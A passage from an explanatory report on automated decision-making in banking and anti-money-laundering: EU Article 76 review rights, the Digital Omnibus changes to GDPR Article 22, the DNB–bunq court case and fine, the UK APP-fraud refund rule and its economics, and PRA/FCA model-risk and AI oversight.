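|---|---|---|
| "We closed your account for regulatory reasons" | None | Low |
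| "You received payments from 31 new payers and sent the money abroad, which does not fit the information we hold" | She can correct the misunderstanding | Fairly low, as she knows the facts |
| "Our model rated you 0.93 as a possible money mule" | She learns the suspicion but not the cause | High |
| "We have reported you to the authorities" | She may hire a lawyer | Forbidden |

The bank also has to answer everyone in the same way. If it explains closures fully to customers it has not reported and sends the others a vague sentence, anyone who gets the vague sentence can guess that they have been reported. A compliance department that notices this may decide to be vague with everybody. Giving everybody the relevant facts about their account would be fairer and just as safe.

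A real money mule who reads the bank's letter may use fewer payers next time. One possible solution, based on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, is to give the sensitive details to the data-protection authority and let it decide. But that ruling was about trade secrets and other people's data, and it does not settle whether a bank may hand over information covered by the ban on tipping off.

The bank could have avoided most of this by asking the teacher about the payments before deciding. Banks routinely ask such questions as part of due diligence, and they can do so without mentioning a suspicion. The American agencies' statement of September 2026 gave banks similar freedom.

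If the bank does not change its mind, the teacher has several options. Article 76 gives her a right to challenge the decision but sets no deadline and names no body to hear it, so she would start with the bank and then try the financial ombudsman or similar body in her country. She can complain to the data-protection authority for free. If it rejects her complaint, a court can review the authority's decision in full, as the CJEU confirmed in the SCHUFA case. She can also sue the bank directly and claim compensation. The anti-money-laundering supervisor can order the bank to improve its controls, but it does not usually settle individual disputes.

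These routes are slow, and the teacher has only two months. OQ complained in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won her case in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in 2025. EU law generally entitles the teacher to a basic payment account at another bank, but that bank must refuse if accepting her would breach anti-money-laundering law, and its model may also flag the school trip.

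### Do reviewers overturn scores?

Article 76 does not define its most important word, "meaningful". Under guidelines on the GDPR that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test in 2023 to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

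Studies outside banking show how much reviewers can differ. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to a 2015 study by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. They were short of time and worried about having to justify changes to their superiors.

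The opposite happened at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its software scores the risk to each reported child, and workers disagreed with it about a third of the time. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) found that the workers' decisions cut the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation to 9%, from the 20% that the software alone would have produced. The workers knew what the caller had alleged, which the software did not take into account.

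Access to information beyond the model's inputs probably matters more than any instruction to think independently. An analyst who sees only those inputs and the model's score has little reason to disagree with it, but one who can phone the music teacher will quickly learn about the school trip.

However, reviewers do not reliably notice when a model is biased. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A human check may catch individual mistakes, such as the teacher's, and still miss a model's bias against migrants.

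The best figures available for banks, those from OCBC, do not show whether its analysts rejected the right alerts.

The rejection rate alone does not show how well reviewers catch a model's mistakes. In an invented example, a model recommends closing 1,000 accounts a month, and reviewers reject 20 of the recommendations. If the model was wrong about 20 customers, the reviewers may have caught every mistake, but if it was wrong about 200, they missed at least 180 honest people. The bank can tell these situations apart with planted cases, which can also test an AI agent. It would use old cases in which a high-scoring customer later proved to be innocent, and make that proof available to any reviewer who asks for it. If reviewers clear 45 of 50 such customers, their intervention is meaningful, but if they clear only five, they are mostly approving what the model recommends.

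Article 76 does not require banks to run this test or record how often reviewers disagree with a score. Supervisors could ask for both figures before July 2027, while banks are still deciding how many reviewers to hire.

### Pending changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would reword Article 22 to permit automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a company may rely on the contract justification even if a human could have taken the decision. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the new wording would abandon the existing prohibition and its limited exceptions.

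The member states resisted the change to Article 22, and the first compromise text left it out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, restored the wording about a right and kept the safeguards. It also kept the idea that a decision can be automated even if a human could make it. If a company has several equally effective automated methods, it should use the least intrusive.

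The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and it had none by 25 October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force.

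The change to the contract justification would matter most to applicants refused because of a fraud score. At present they can argue that the bank did not need to automate the refusal because an employee could have checked a passport. Under the May draft that argument would be much weaker, and they would have to rely on asking for human review afterwards. Customers whose accounts a bank closes over suspected money laundering would lose less, because Article 76 would still require a person to be involved before the closure.

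## The Dutch central bank and bunq

American supervisors mostly encouraged banks to try machine learning against money laundering, but De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, was sceptical. DNB examined the online bank bunq in November 2018 and ordered it in July 2019 to change how it checked its customers. bunq challenged the order in court, and on 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled that DNB had not proved bunq's data-driven method unlawful (ECLI:NL:CBB:2022:707). Dutch judges rarely rule against a supervisor, according to a newspaper quoted in *Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules* (DutchNews.nl, 2022). Less than three years after the ruling, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for failing to follow up on suspicious signals, many of them from bunq's own monitoring system.

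### A profile instead of a question

The Dutch anti-money-laundering law, the Wwft, requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of a customer's account before opening it, so that the bank can judge the risk. Banks usually do this with interviews and questionnaires. bunq, an app-based bank, instead assigned each new private customer a "regular user profile". Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives examples of the profile's limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000.

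bunq derived the profile from its customers' data, partly with artificial intelligence, and assumed that a new customer would behave like the vast majority. According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, it then kept checking whether each customer still fitted. When one did not, bunq asked questions and changed the profile if necessary. A student who paid rent and bought groceries would never hear from the bank, but if companies began sending her €15,000 a month, bunq would ask her why.

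Ali Niknam, the bank's founder, defended this approach in a letter to users, writing that the questionnaires at traditional banks amounted to asking people "Are you a fraudster?" (bunq, 2022). This is a fair point, since a money mule will say that the account is for wages. Faking months of ordinary payments takes more effort than faking one answer.

But a false answer can also be useful. If a customer says that an account is for wages and then receives money from twenty strangers, the bank can investigate the contradiction. Without the answer, it can only compare her with other people. A money mule could also stay within the profile's published limits on payments and balance. Someone who receives €2,000 every day and sends it on the same evening moves €60,000 in a month, with only 60 payments in and out and never more than €10,000 in the account. bunq's other monitoring might catch this.

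### What the tribunal decided

DNB argued that bunq had assumed the purpose of private accounts without establishing it, and had learned the real purpose only later, by monitoring payments. DNB also thought that bunq could not tell which payments were unusual for a particular customer, because all private customers started with the same profile. It objected that bunq had updated the files of existing business customers using information it already held, without asking the customers anything.

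The tribunal disagreed on all three points. The law requires a bank to know enough about the customer to assess the risk, but does not prescribe how. A reasoned assumption could provide that knowledge. The later monitoring only tested whether the assumption still held, so bunq had not waited until the account was in use to establish its purpose. The tribunal therefore accepted the profile, and DNB's complaint about monitoring also failed because it rested on the same objection.

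bunq lost on three other duties. Allen & Overy mention only two of them, but DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists all three, and DNB later cited the paragraph of the judgment that confirms the third.

| Issue | DNB's complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of private accounts | bunq assumed it from data | Not proved |
| Purpose of existing business accounts | bunq relied on information it already held | Not proved |
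| Transaction monitoring | A standard profile cannot show what is unusual for one customer | Not proved |
| Source of funds | bunq did too little to find out where customers' money came from | Proved |
| Beneficial owners | bunq did too little to identify the people who ultimately own or control its business customers | Proved |
| Politically exposed persons | bunq did not apply the stricter checks for people in important public positions, who carry a higher corruption risk | Proved |

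The duties that bunq breached are hard to meet with a statistical profile. Data on similar customers can suggest that a student's account is for daily spending, but someone has to obtain evidence about a particular company or minister to establish who owns the company or how the minister paid for a house.

bunq (2022) announced the ruling as a landmark victory for modern technology, and several news reports described it as permission to use AI. That overstates it a little, because the dispute was mainly about whether a bank must ask customers for information that it can infer. Pinsent Masons' *Ruling on use of AI in banking security* gives a more careful reading: DNB should not make manual processes mandatory, and AI-based checks are legitimate in principle.

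### Who has to prove what

DNB may order a bank to end a breach only if there is a breach, and the tribunal required DNB to prove it. Where DNB lacked proof, it had no power to give the order. The open legal standard made a breach harder to prove. If the law had required banks to ask every customer about the purpose of the account, DNB could have won by showing that bunq did not ask. Because the law only required sufficient knowledge, DNB had to show that bunq's knowledge was insufficient.

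bunq had explained in detail how its method worked and why it reduced the risk of money laundering, according to a statement from the tribunal quoted in Vixio's *’A Historic Day’* (2022). DNB mostly relied on the fact that bunq had not asked. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reports that DNB could not convince the judges that the information from data analysis was inadequate for checking private customers, or that a bank could learn which services a business customer used only by asking the customer.

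Neither the three law firms' accounts of the case nor bunq's own statements mention an error rate, a sample of investigated customers or a comparison with a questionnaire. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the method catches launderers. bunq gave a plausible explanation of its method, and DNB did not show that the explanation was wrong.

A fairly simple test could have produced better evidence. Suppose bunq had asked 10,000 randomly chosen new customers what their accounts were for, but left the answers unused for a year while it applied its normal method. It could then have compared the customers its method flagged with those whose answers looked suspicious given their payments. Investigators would only have needed to examine customers flagged by one method but not the other, because the rest would not help to choose between the methods.

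In this invented test, the profile flags 590 customers whom the answers would have cleared, and 25 of them are money mules. The answers flag 290 whom the profile missed, and two of them are mules. With these results, DNB would have had little reason to insist on questions. If 20 of the 290 had been mules, DNB could have shown that bunq was missing people whom a simple question would have exposed. At an hour per customer, the 880 investigations would take one person about five months. The test would not count people whom the questions deter from opening an account, but it would still be much better evidence than a description of the method.

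Only bunq had the customers needed to run this test, and the ruling gave it little reason to do so. It won without the test, and a bad result would have given DNB its proof. There are still good reasons to leave the burden of proof on the supervisor. Otherwise a supervisor's habits could become law without a vote by legislators, and a bank with a better method would have to convince officials who preferred the old one. A sensible compromise would leave the burden there but require a bank that replaces an established check to test the replacement and give the supervisor the results. American supervisors asked for much the same when they told banks in 2011 guidance to validate models before use.

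In its 2019 order, DNB demanded an outside validation of whether bunq had carried out the order, but not of whether its model detected launderers. The tribunal held that neither this validation nor the signed management statement DNB also wanted was necessary to end the proven breaches.

### The flower trader

While the case went through the courts, DNB kept examining bunq. In June 2021 it found that some of the breaches were continuing, and in 2022 it began a new examination covering transactions from January 2021 to May 2022. DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), the decision of 6 May 2025 that imposed the fine, describes four high-risk customers in detail.

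When one of these customers, a flower trader, opened its account, bunq expected it to move between €20,000 and €40,000 a month. Within months, the high volume and the number of alerts from the monitoring system led bunq to ask for an explanation. The trader replied that it had suppliers in the Netherlands, Ecuador, Kenya, Israel and Colombia. It attached a list of its main suppliers, nearly all of them Dutch, and said it expected a monthly turnover in the millions on the account. A bunq analyst noted a figure of €1.5 million, at least 37 times the original estimate, wrote that the documents "show full transparency from the user" and proposed clearing the account, and a colleague agreed.

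DNB compared the answers with the payments and found no payments to or from Ecuador, Kenya, Israel or Colombia. A large part of the incoming money came from Russia and Belarus, and much of the outgoing money went to the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The trader had done a great deal of business with several companies that were not on its lists, and bunq's file contained no questions about them. There were also many large, round sums. DNB accepts that these can be innocent, because buyers in Eastern Europe often pay for flowers in advance, but says bunq should have looked into them, since launderers can imitate the practice.

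This case weakens both sides' arguments from 2022. Niknam was right that customers' answers are unreliable, but those answers also made the payments look odd, as DNB would have predicted. The monitoring system correctly raised alerts, but staff made the mistake of reading the documents without comparing them with the account.

### Why a lawful method was no defence

DNB found similar problems in the other files. Analysts often closed alerts as "not unusual" without giving a reason, or with a reason that DNB could not follow. When they did investigate, they usually looked at the single payment and not at the customer as a whole. bunq could not show why it reported some transactions to the Dutch financial-intelligence unit but not similar ones, which DNB considered too arbitrary.

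The 2022 ruling did not protect bunq from any of this, because it concerned how a bank may learn what is normal for a customer. The law separately requires a bank to find out what an unusual payment means. bunq argued that no monitoring system is completely watertight. That is true, and it would help a bank that had missed a payment, but not one that had noticed the payment and closed the alert without a reason. The tribunal had also said that under open standards a supervisor can still hold a bank's wrong judgements against it, provided the supervisor gives its reasons.

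A supervisor can also prove poor handling much more easily than a poor model, because it can read a file and see whether the questions are there. DNB still bears the burden of proof, but a bank that has not recorded its reasons has no evidence to counter DNB's account. In its answer to bunq's objections, *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), DNB says that the design of the monitoring system is primarily up to the bank. It therefore declined to discuss how well bunq's mix of fixed rules and machine learning worked, and judged only whether each file as a whole showed the result that the law requires.

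Method and handling cannot be fully separated here, because DNB also found that the system had missed some conspicuous transactions and concluded that the system was not always adequate. DNB did not say whether a rule, a learned model or a threshold caused the misses.

### How DNB chose the files

DNB itself used machine learning to help choose which of bunq's private customers to examine. bunq supplied customer and transaction data with numbers in place of names. DNB built a profile of each customer and ran an "isolation forest", an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random points. A customer separated from all the others after only a few splits is unusual. DNB's staff made the final choice from the results. They picked the business customers by hand because these were too different from one another for the algorithm.

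DNB examined 36 files, of which bunq chose four, and found the monitoring inadequate in 24. bunq objected that the selection was unrepresentative, but it did not need to be, because DNB fined bunq for specific breaches and did not claim that two-thirds of all its files were deficient. DNB wrote up only four cases in full because each one requires so much detail.

The selection also limits the findings, because the fine concerns only customers whom bunq itself had rated high-risk. Monitoring matters most for these customers, but the 2022 dispute was largely about people whom bunq assumed to be ordinary. DNB would have had to examine low-risk customers to find out whether launderers were getting past the regular user profile, and it had the data and an algorithm that could have helped.

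bunq's main objection to the fine was about a telephone call. It says that in September 2023 DNB promised to take no further action over earlier events if bunq dropped an appeal in another case. DNB denies this. It rejected all of bunq's objections on 14 October 2025, and bunq went to court on 24 November, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). No ruling seems to have appeared since, so the fine may yet change. The courts have cut bunq's fines before. DNB reduced two earlier ones after the 2022 judgment, and a Rotterdam court then reduced them sharply.

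### What DNB says about technology now

DNB was already changing its approach before it lost the case. In September 2022 it published a report, *Van herstel naar balans* ("From recovery to balance"), which called for more targeted, risk-based checks, according to VBK's *Trendbreuk in toezicht DNB bij bestrijding financieel-economische criminaliteit* (2022). bunq says the report also recommended machine learning. On the day of the judgment, DNB promised to include the ruling in its talks with banks about risk-based checks and technology. When asked about the case in parliament, the finance minister left its consequences for supervision to DNB, according to the record on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site.

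By October 2025 DNB was telling bunq that it expects banks to ask customers only for the information that their risk calls for, which is close to what bunq had argued in court about ordinary customers. DNB added that banks must estimate that risk correctly, and that it would concentrate its own supervision on the riskiest customers and parts of the sector. Its fines fit this focus. In July 2026 ABN AMRO disclosed an €8.5 million DNB fine for structural shortcomings in its checks on high-risk customers, according to Nieuws.nl's *ABN AMRO krijgt miljoenenboete om antiwitwascontroles* (2026).

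Banks in the Netherlands have more freedom to choose a method than in 2019, but also a clear warning to document what they do with its results. They know less about how to show that the customers a model rates low-risk really are low-risk. Payment Expert's *DNB fines bunq $3 million for AML monitoring failures* (2025) concludes that documentation, consistency and prompt reporting matter as much as a sophisticated model. A bank that followed this advice would keep better files on the customers its model flags, but might still never check the ones it clears.

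### Discrimination and closed accounts

A standard profile also affects honest customers unequally. Under the limits that Allen & Overy quote, a 61-year-old with four payments a month falls outside the profile on age alone. The harm is small if the bank only asks the customer a question, and greater if it blocks the account. DNB's preferred method of asking every customer the same question singles no one out, but this advantage seems to have played little part in the case.

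Asking every customer the same questions does not guarantee equal treatment, because someone still has to judge the answers and decide whom to check further, as ING did with its two clients with foreign surnames. Findings based on individual complaints show that discrimination happened, but not how often, and most customers never learn why a bank chose them for a check. A bank could measure how often its analysts discriminate by giving them copies of the same files with different surnames and comparing how often they ask for more documents. For a machine-learned profile, it could compare false-positive rates between groups.

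*De impact van AI op de financiële sector en het toezicht*, by DNB and the Dutch markets supervisor, the AFM, lists discrimination and exclusion among the risks of AI in finance, along with poor data, wrong results and decisions that nobody can explain. DNB's own criteria for choosing which bunq customers to examine included countries and a customer's age relative to the amounts passing through the account. Those are reasonable signs of risk, and examining an account harms a customer less than closing it. But a bank that used the same criteria to decide which accounts to restrict would need to check which customers they affected.

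Customers' complaints against bunq have had mixed results. Kifid (2025), an opinion from the Dutch complaints body for financial services, concerns a consumer whose account bunq had closed immediately over unusual activity. When the consumer asked why, bunq cited the Wwft article that requires secrecy about reports. Kifid upheld the claim at least in part, but its opinion did not bind the bank. In a binding decision, Kifid (2026) allowed bunq to close an account over cryptocurrency investments and signs of improper use. The AFM has also fined bunq €170,000 for responding late to seven fraud victims, according to NL Times' *Bank Bunq fined 170,000 euros over delayed responses to fraud victims* (2026).

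Another customer, De Winter, believed that a bunq algorithm had classified him as a risk and demanded to see its logic. bunq had investigated him and blocked his accounts, then lifted the block. The judge considered the block premature but found that an employee, not the system, had decided to start the investigation, and that people had carried out every later step, Computable reported. De Winter planned to appeal. From July 2027, Article 76 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will entitle customers to an explanation of decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems, even if an employee had the final say.

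## UK payment-fraud refunds and model risk rules

DNB tried to improve bunq's checks by giving it orders, while the United Kingdom relies more on financial incentives. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, so a firm that misses a scam usually pays part of the loss. No rule requires these firms to use machine learning, but a better fraud model now reduces the refunds they owe.

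In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim believes a false story and sends the money themselves, to an account they don't control. A fake landlord might ask for a deposit, or a caller posing as a police officer might tell a pensioner to move her savings to a "safe" account. This fraud is hard to detect because the real customer makes the payment, on their usual phone and with the right password. Victims reported about 207,000 cases in 2022, according to *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees the UK's payment networks.

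### The refund rule

The PSR's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) explains that the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 required the PSR to write a refund rule for fraudulent payments over Faster Payments, the network for instant transfers between UK accounts. The rule protects consumers, charities and very small businesses. It does not cover transfers abroad, card payments, or disputes that don't involve fraud, such as one over a builder's bad work. A parallel Bank of England rule covers CHAPS, the network people often use for house purchases.

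The firm that sent the payment must refund the customer, normally within five business days, and can then collect half from the firm that received it. Linklaters' *The PSR’s final decision on fighting APP scams has landed* notes that the rule applies to any firm offering UK accounts that can send or receive Faster Payments, even if it has no direct connection to the network. Making the receiving firm pay was the bolder change, because that firm opened the fraudster's account and had previously faced few consequences for doing so.

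The PSR (2024) set out two exceptions to the refund requirement in a presentation to the industry. A firm can refuse to refund a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. The PSR intends gross negligence to be a high bar, and a firm cannot use this exception if the customer's vulnerability made them easier to deceive.

A firm may also withhold an excess of up to £100 from each claim, except from vulnerable customers. If a customer loses £1,000, the sending firm can refund £900 and collect £450 from the receiving firm. If it refunds the full £1,000, it still collects only £450, because it cannot recover any part of a waived excess, according to Freshfields (2024).

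The PSR first proposed no upper limit on refunds, then settled on £415,000 in December 2023. On 26 September 2024, eleven days before the rule took effect, it cut the limit to £85,000 per claim, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR issues policy statement confirming maximum level of reimbursement* (2024). Payment firms had argued that large refunds could bankrupt some of them and deter investors, and the PSR took both concerns into account in its *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024). It estimated in *APP scams reimbursement* (2024) that the lower limit would still fully cover 99.8% of eligible scams by number and 90% by value. The remaining scams involve larger losses that can ruin victims. Someone who loses £200,000 to a fake investment, for example, gets at most £85,000 back. The PSR's *APP scams reimbursement policy* page still lists the £85,000 limit. The government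 announced in March 2025 that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, would absorb the PSR, so the FCA will probably decide on any future change.

Since 30 October 2024, UK payment law has also given firms more time to check suspicious payments. A bank normally has until the end of the next business day to carry out a transfer, but a sending firm can now hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order. The firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has deceived the customer, and must need the extra time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must tell the customer about the hold and the reason for it, unless that would be unlawful. It must also cover any interest and charges that the delay causes.

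### When stopping a payment pays

A customer is about to send £2,100 to someone she has never paid before. If the payment is a scam and goes through, the bank refunds £2,000 after deducting the £100 excess, then recovers £1,000 of that, so it loses £1,000. Suppose the bank loses £20 on average when it stops a genuine payment, because of the phone call and the small chance that an annoyed customer leaves.

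Let *p* be the probability that the payment is a scam, *L* the bank's loss from a scam that goes through, and *C* its cost of stopping a genuine payment. Letting the payment through costs *pL* on average, and stopping it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The two are equal when *p* = *C* / (*L* + *C*). If *L* is £1,000 and *C* is £20, that is 20 / 1,020, or about 2%. At a 1% chance of fraud, letting the payment through costs £10 on average and stopping it costs £19.80, so the bank should let it through. At 3%, the costs are £30 and £19.40, so the bank should stop it.

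The threshold depends heavily on who is liable:

| Who bears the loss | What the bank saves by stopping a scam | Fraud probability at which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|
| The victim, though the bank loses £80 in complaints and lost custom | £80 | 20% |
| The two firms equally, as now | £1,000 | 2% |
| The two firms equally, but half the victims insist on paying anyway | £500 on average | 3.8% |
| The sending bank alone | £2,000 | 1% |

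The change at large banks was smaller than the first row suggests, because many of them had been refunding some victims under a voluntary code since 2019. The third row matters because fraudsters coach their victims to lie to the bank. A pensioner who believes the caller is a police officer may also believe that the bank's staff are the criminals.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments like this one, of which 500 are scams. With a 20% threshold it stops 1,000 payments, including 300 scams. With a 2% threshold it stops 3,500 payments, including 400 scams. The lower threshold prevents 100 more scams and delays 2,400 more honest customers.

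The bank saves £100,000 in refunds and spends £48,000 on the extra calls and lost business, so it will make the change. Fraudsters lose £210,000. After the bank's costs, everyone else together is £162,000 better off, less whatever the delays cost the 2,400 honest customers. The change is worthwhile overall if a delay costs an honest customer less than about £67 on average. Most would lose only ten minutes and be irritated, but someone who misses the deadline for a house purchase could lose thousands of pounds, and the bank's own cost of £20 per delayed customer includes hardly any of that loss.

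The excess gives banks less reason to stop small payments. On a £150 payment, the refund is £50 and the bank's share is £25, so the payment is worth stopping only if the chance of fraud is above 44%. If the customer is vulnerable, there is no excess, the bank's share is £75 and the threshold falls to 21%. The rule that protects vulnerable people from loss therefore also gives banks a reason to question their payments more often. A £20,100 payment is worth stopping at a 0.2% chance of fraud, unless the bank allows for the greater harm of wrongly delaying a large sum.

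A bank needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to hold a payment for four days, and it is doubtful that a one-in-fifty chance of fraud is enough. It could still show the customer a warning or phone her within the normal time limit. The calculation gives the bank a reason to act, and a sensible bank would start with the step that least inconveniences honest customers.

The receiving firm makes a similar calculation about accounts. Suppose an honest customer's account earns it £30 a year, and a money mule's account costs it £3,000 in contributions to refunds. Closing an account then saves the firm money if the chance that its owner is a mule exceeds about 1%. Firms do not close accounts that readily, because they have other duties to their customers and would lose many of them. But new customers with small balances, such as foreign students, are worth least to the firm and look most like mules.

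### Refunds and losses so far

The PSR's first figures showed that victims got back 86% of the money lost in eligible scams between 7 October and the end of December 2024. Firms cited gross negligence to reject only about 2% of claims. In 2023 the largest banking groups refunded about two-thirds of APP losses, though that figure covered a somewhat different set of cases.

It is less clear whether fraud has fallen. In the first half of 2026, losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 22% to £316 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, fell by 2% to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, and show losses before any refunds.

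The rise does not prove the rule has failed. Nobody knows what losses would have been without it, and the total includes scams the rule does not cover, such as those involving payments abroad. Criminals who find it harder to use stolen cards may also have turned to tricking people. Some firms warned that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The figures fit that explanation too, but are not enough to distinguish it from the others.

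UK Finance blames technology and telephone companies, and wants the law to place stronger obligations on them. Two-thirds of APP scams begin on tech platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). Banks want other companies to share the cost of refunds, but their argument is reasonable because a platform can remove a fake advert before anyone reads it, while the bank sees only the payment, after the fraudster has spent weeks gaining the victim's trust.

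There is much less information on how fraud checks affect honest customers. UK Finance reports that its members prevented about £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, but no public statistic seems to count the genuine payments they stopped. Figures on closed accounts mostly predate the refund rule. Eight large banks told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in 2024 that they had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, for reasons that ranged from dormancy to suspected crime. The FCA could collect figures on stopped genuine payments and closed accounts from the firms that already report their refunds.

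### The PRA's model risk principles

The calculation above works only if the model's probabilities are right. If payments that the model rates at 2% are scams only 0.5% of the time, stopping each one saves the bank £5 in refunds on average and costs it nearly £20. The refund rule does not require anyone to check the probabilities. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, asks for such checks from only some of the firms that pay refunds.

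The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) contains five principles on model risk, in effect since 17 May 2024. A bank should list its models, rank them by importance and complexity, and make its board and a named senior manager responsible for them. It should develop and use them with care, have people independent of the developers validate them, and restrict or adjust any model with known weaknesses. Like the American guidance of 2011, *SS1/23* states what the supervisor expects and is not a binding rule.

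The PRA's approach is now broader than the American one in two ways that matter for fraud checks. Its definition of model risk includes breaking the law and damaging the bank's reputation as well as losing money, so a scandal over wrongly frozen accounts would count. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying model controls to complex fixed rules that materially affect decisions, while US supervisors dropped such rules from their guidance in April 2026.

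The principles also cover machine learning. When judging a model's complexity, a bank can consider how hard the model is to explain and how easily its data could introduce bias. If a model keeps retraining itself, the bank should watch for small changes that add up to a different model. The PRA expects banks to hold vendors' software to the same standard as their own. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, wrote that the PRA had "deliberately included factors relevant to the use of AI models" and would build on them in 2026. The PRA had already discussed explainability, independent validation and monitoring of AI models with the chief risk officers of some of its largest firms.

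The principles bind only banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA excludes all other firms, including foreign banks' UK branches and credit unions, but invites them to consider the principles. It first consulted on covering all UK banks and then narrowed the scope, as its *PS6/23* (2023) explains. It promised to clarify later how the principles would apply to the others, according to Deloitte's *From Principle to Practice*.

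Once a bank is in scope, all its models seem to be covered. *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23*, a guest post for UK Finance, reports that Bank of England officials, when asked, confirmed that the principles are not limited to capital models. So a large bank's fraud score should go through independent validation because the bank also models its credit losses. A smaller bank with a simple capital calculation does not face this expectation, even if it has millions of payment customers and uses the same fraud score.

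Payment and e-money firms that are not banks fall outside SS1/23 because the FCA supervises them, not the PRA. Yet some of them have the greatest need for a good model. In the PSR's rankings for 2023, several small firms received far more scam money per million pounds of payments than the large banks did. The PSR cut the refund cap partly because of worries about firms' solvency. Those worries are most serious for small firms, and they are also a good reason to ask these firms whether their models work.

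A firm with thirty employees cannot maintain a separate validation team. Refunds penalise it only for the scams its model misses, and it hardly notices when the model stops too many honest payments. A modest check would be enough for a small firm. Once a quarter, someone who did not build or buy the model could compare its scores with later fraud claims and let a few doubtful payments through.

### How well firms know their systems

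The Bank and the FCA published their latest joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey, though the two groups of firms differ. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely.

The new results suggest that firms understand AI they built themselves better than AI from other companies. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI they had developed themselves, but only 24% said the same of systems from other companies. For those systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and their contract, and 54% found it difficult to apply model risk principles to vendors' models.

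According to the headline of Wraight's article, 53% of the systems that firms consider most important now come from outside the firm, up from 35% in 2024. Firms therefore know least about a growing share of their most important systems. Small payment firms usually buy their fraud software, so they are likely to have the same problem without being subject to the PRA's principles for dealing with it.

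For a fraud model, monitoring matters more than a company-wide AI policy, but fewer firms report doing it. In DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 94% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had such a policy, while only around half reported monitoring systems continuously or reviewing them periodically.

Firms have so far kept AI agents away from the most sensitive decisions. Although 80% of the full-survey firms had deployed agents, only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, and at most 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. At 46% of firms, agents could act within fixed rules. Depending on the rules, such an agent could still hold a customer's payment.

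Firms assessed themselves, and those with something to hide may not have answered fully. The Bank and the FCA say the results apply only to the participating firms.

### The FCA's approach and Parliament's criticism

The FCA supervises both the banks and the payment firms that SS1/23 does not cover, and it has mostly applied its existing rules to AI. The most important is the Consumer Duty of 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. A firm could break this duty by ignoring obvious signs of a scam, or by holding honest people's wages for days without answering the phone. The duty does not set an acceptable rate of missed scams or wrongly held payments.

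The Senior Managers and Certification Regime lets the FCA hold named executives responsible for failures in their area. It has applied to banks, but not to firms licensed only for payments or e-money. This gap is awkward because British officials increasingly emphasise personal responsibility. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than putting a human in the loop. That makes sense for instant payments, provided someone is actually accountable.

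The FCA also encourages firms to use AI. Its "Supercharged Sandbox" gives them realistic data and computing power for experiments. In November 2026, the FCA (2026) launched a platform of real examples of AI in financial services.

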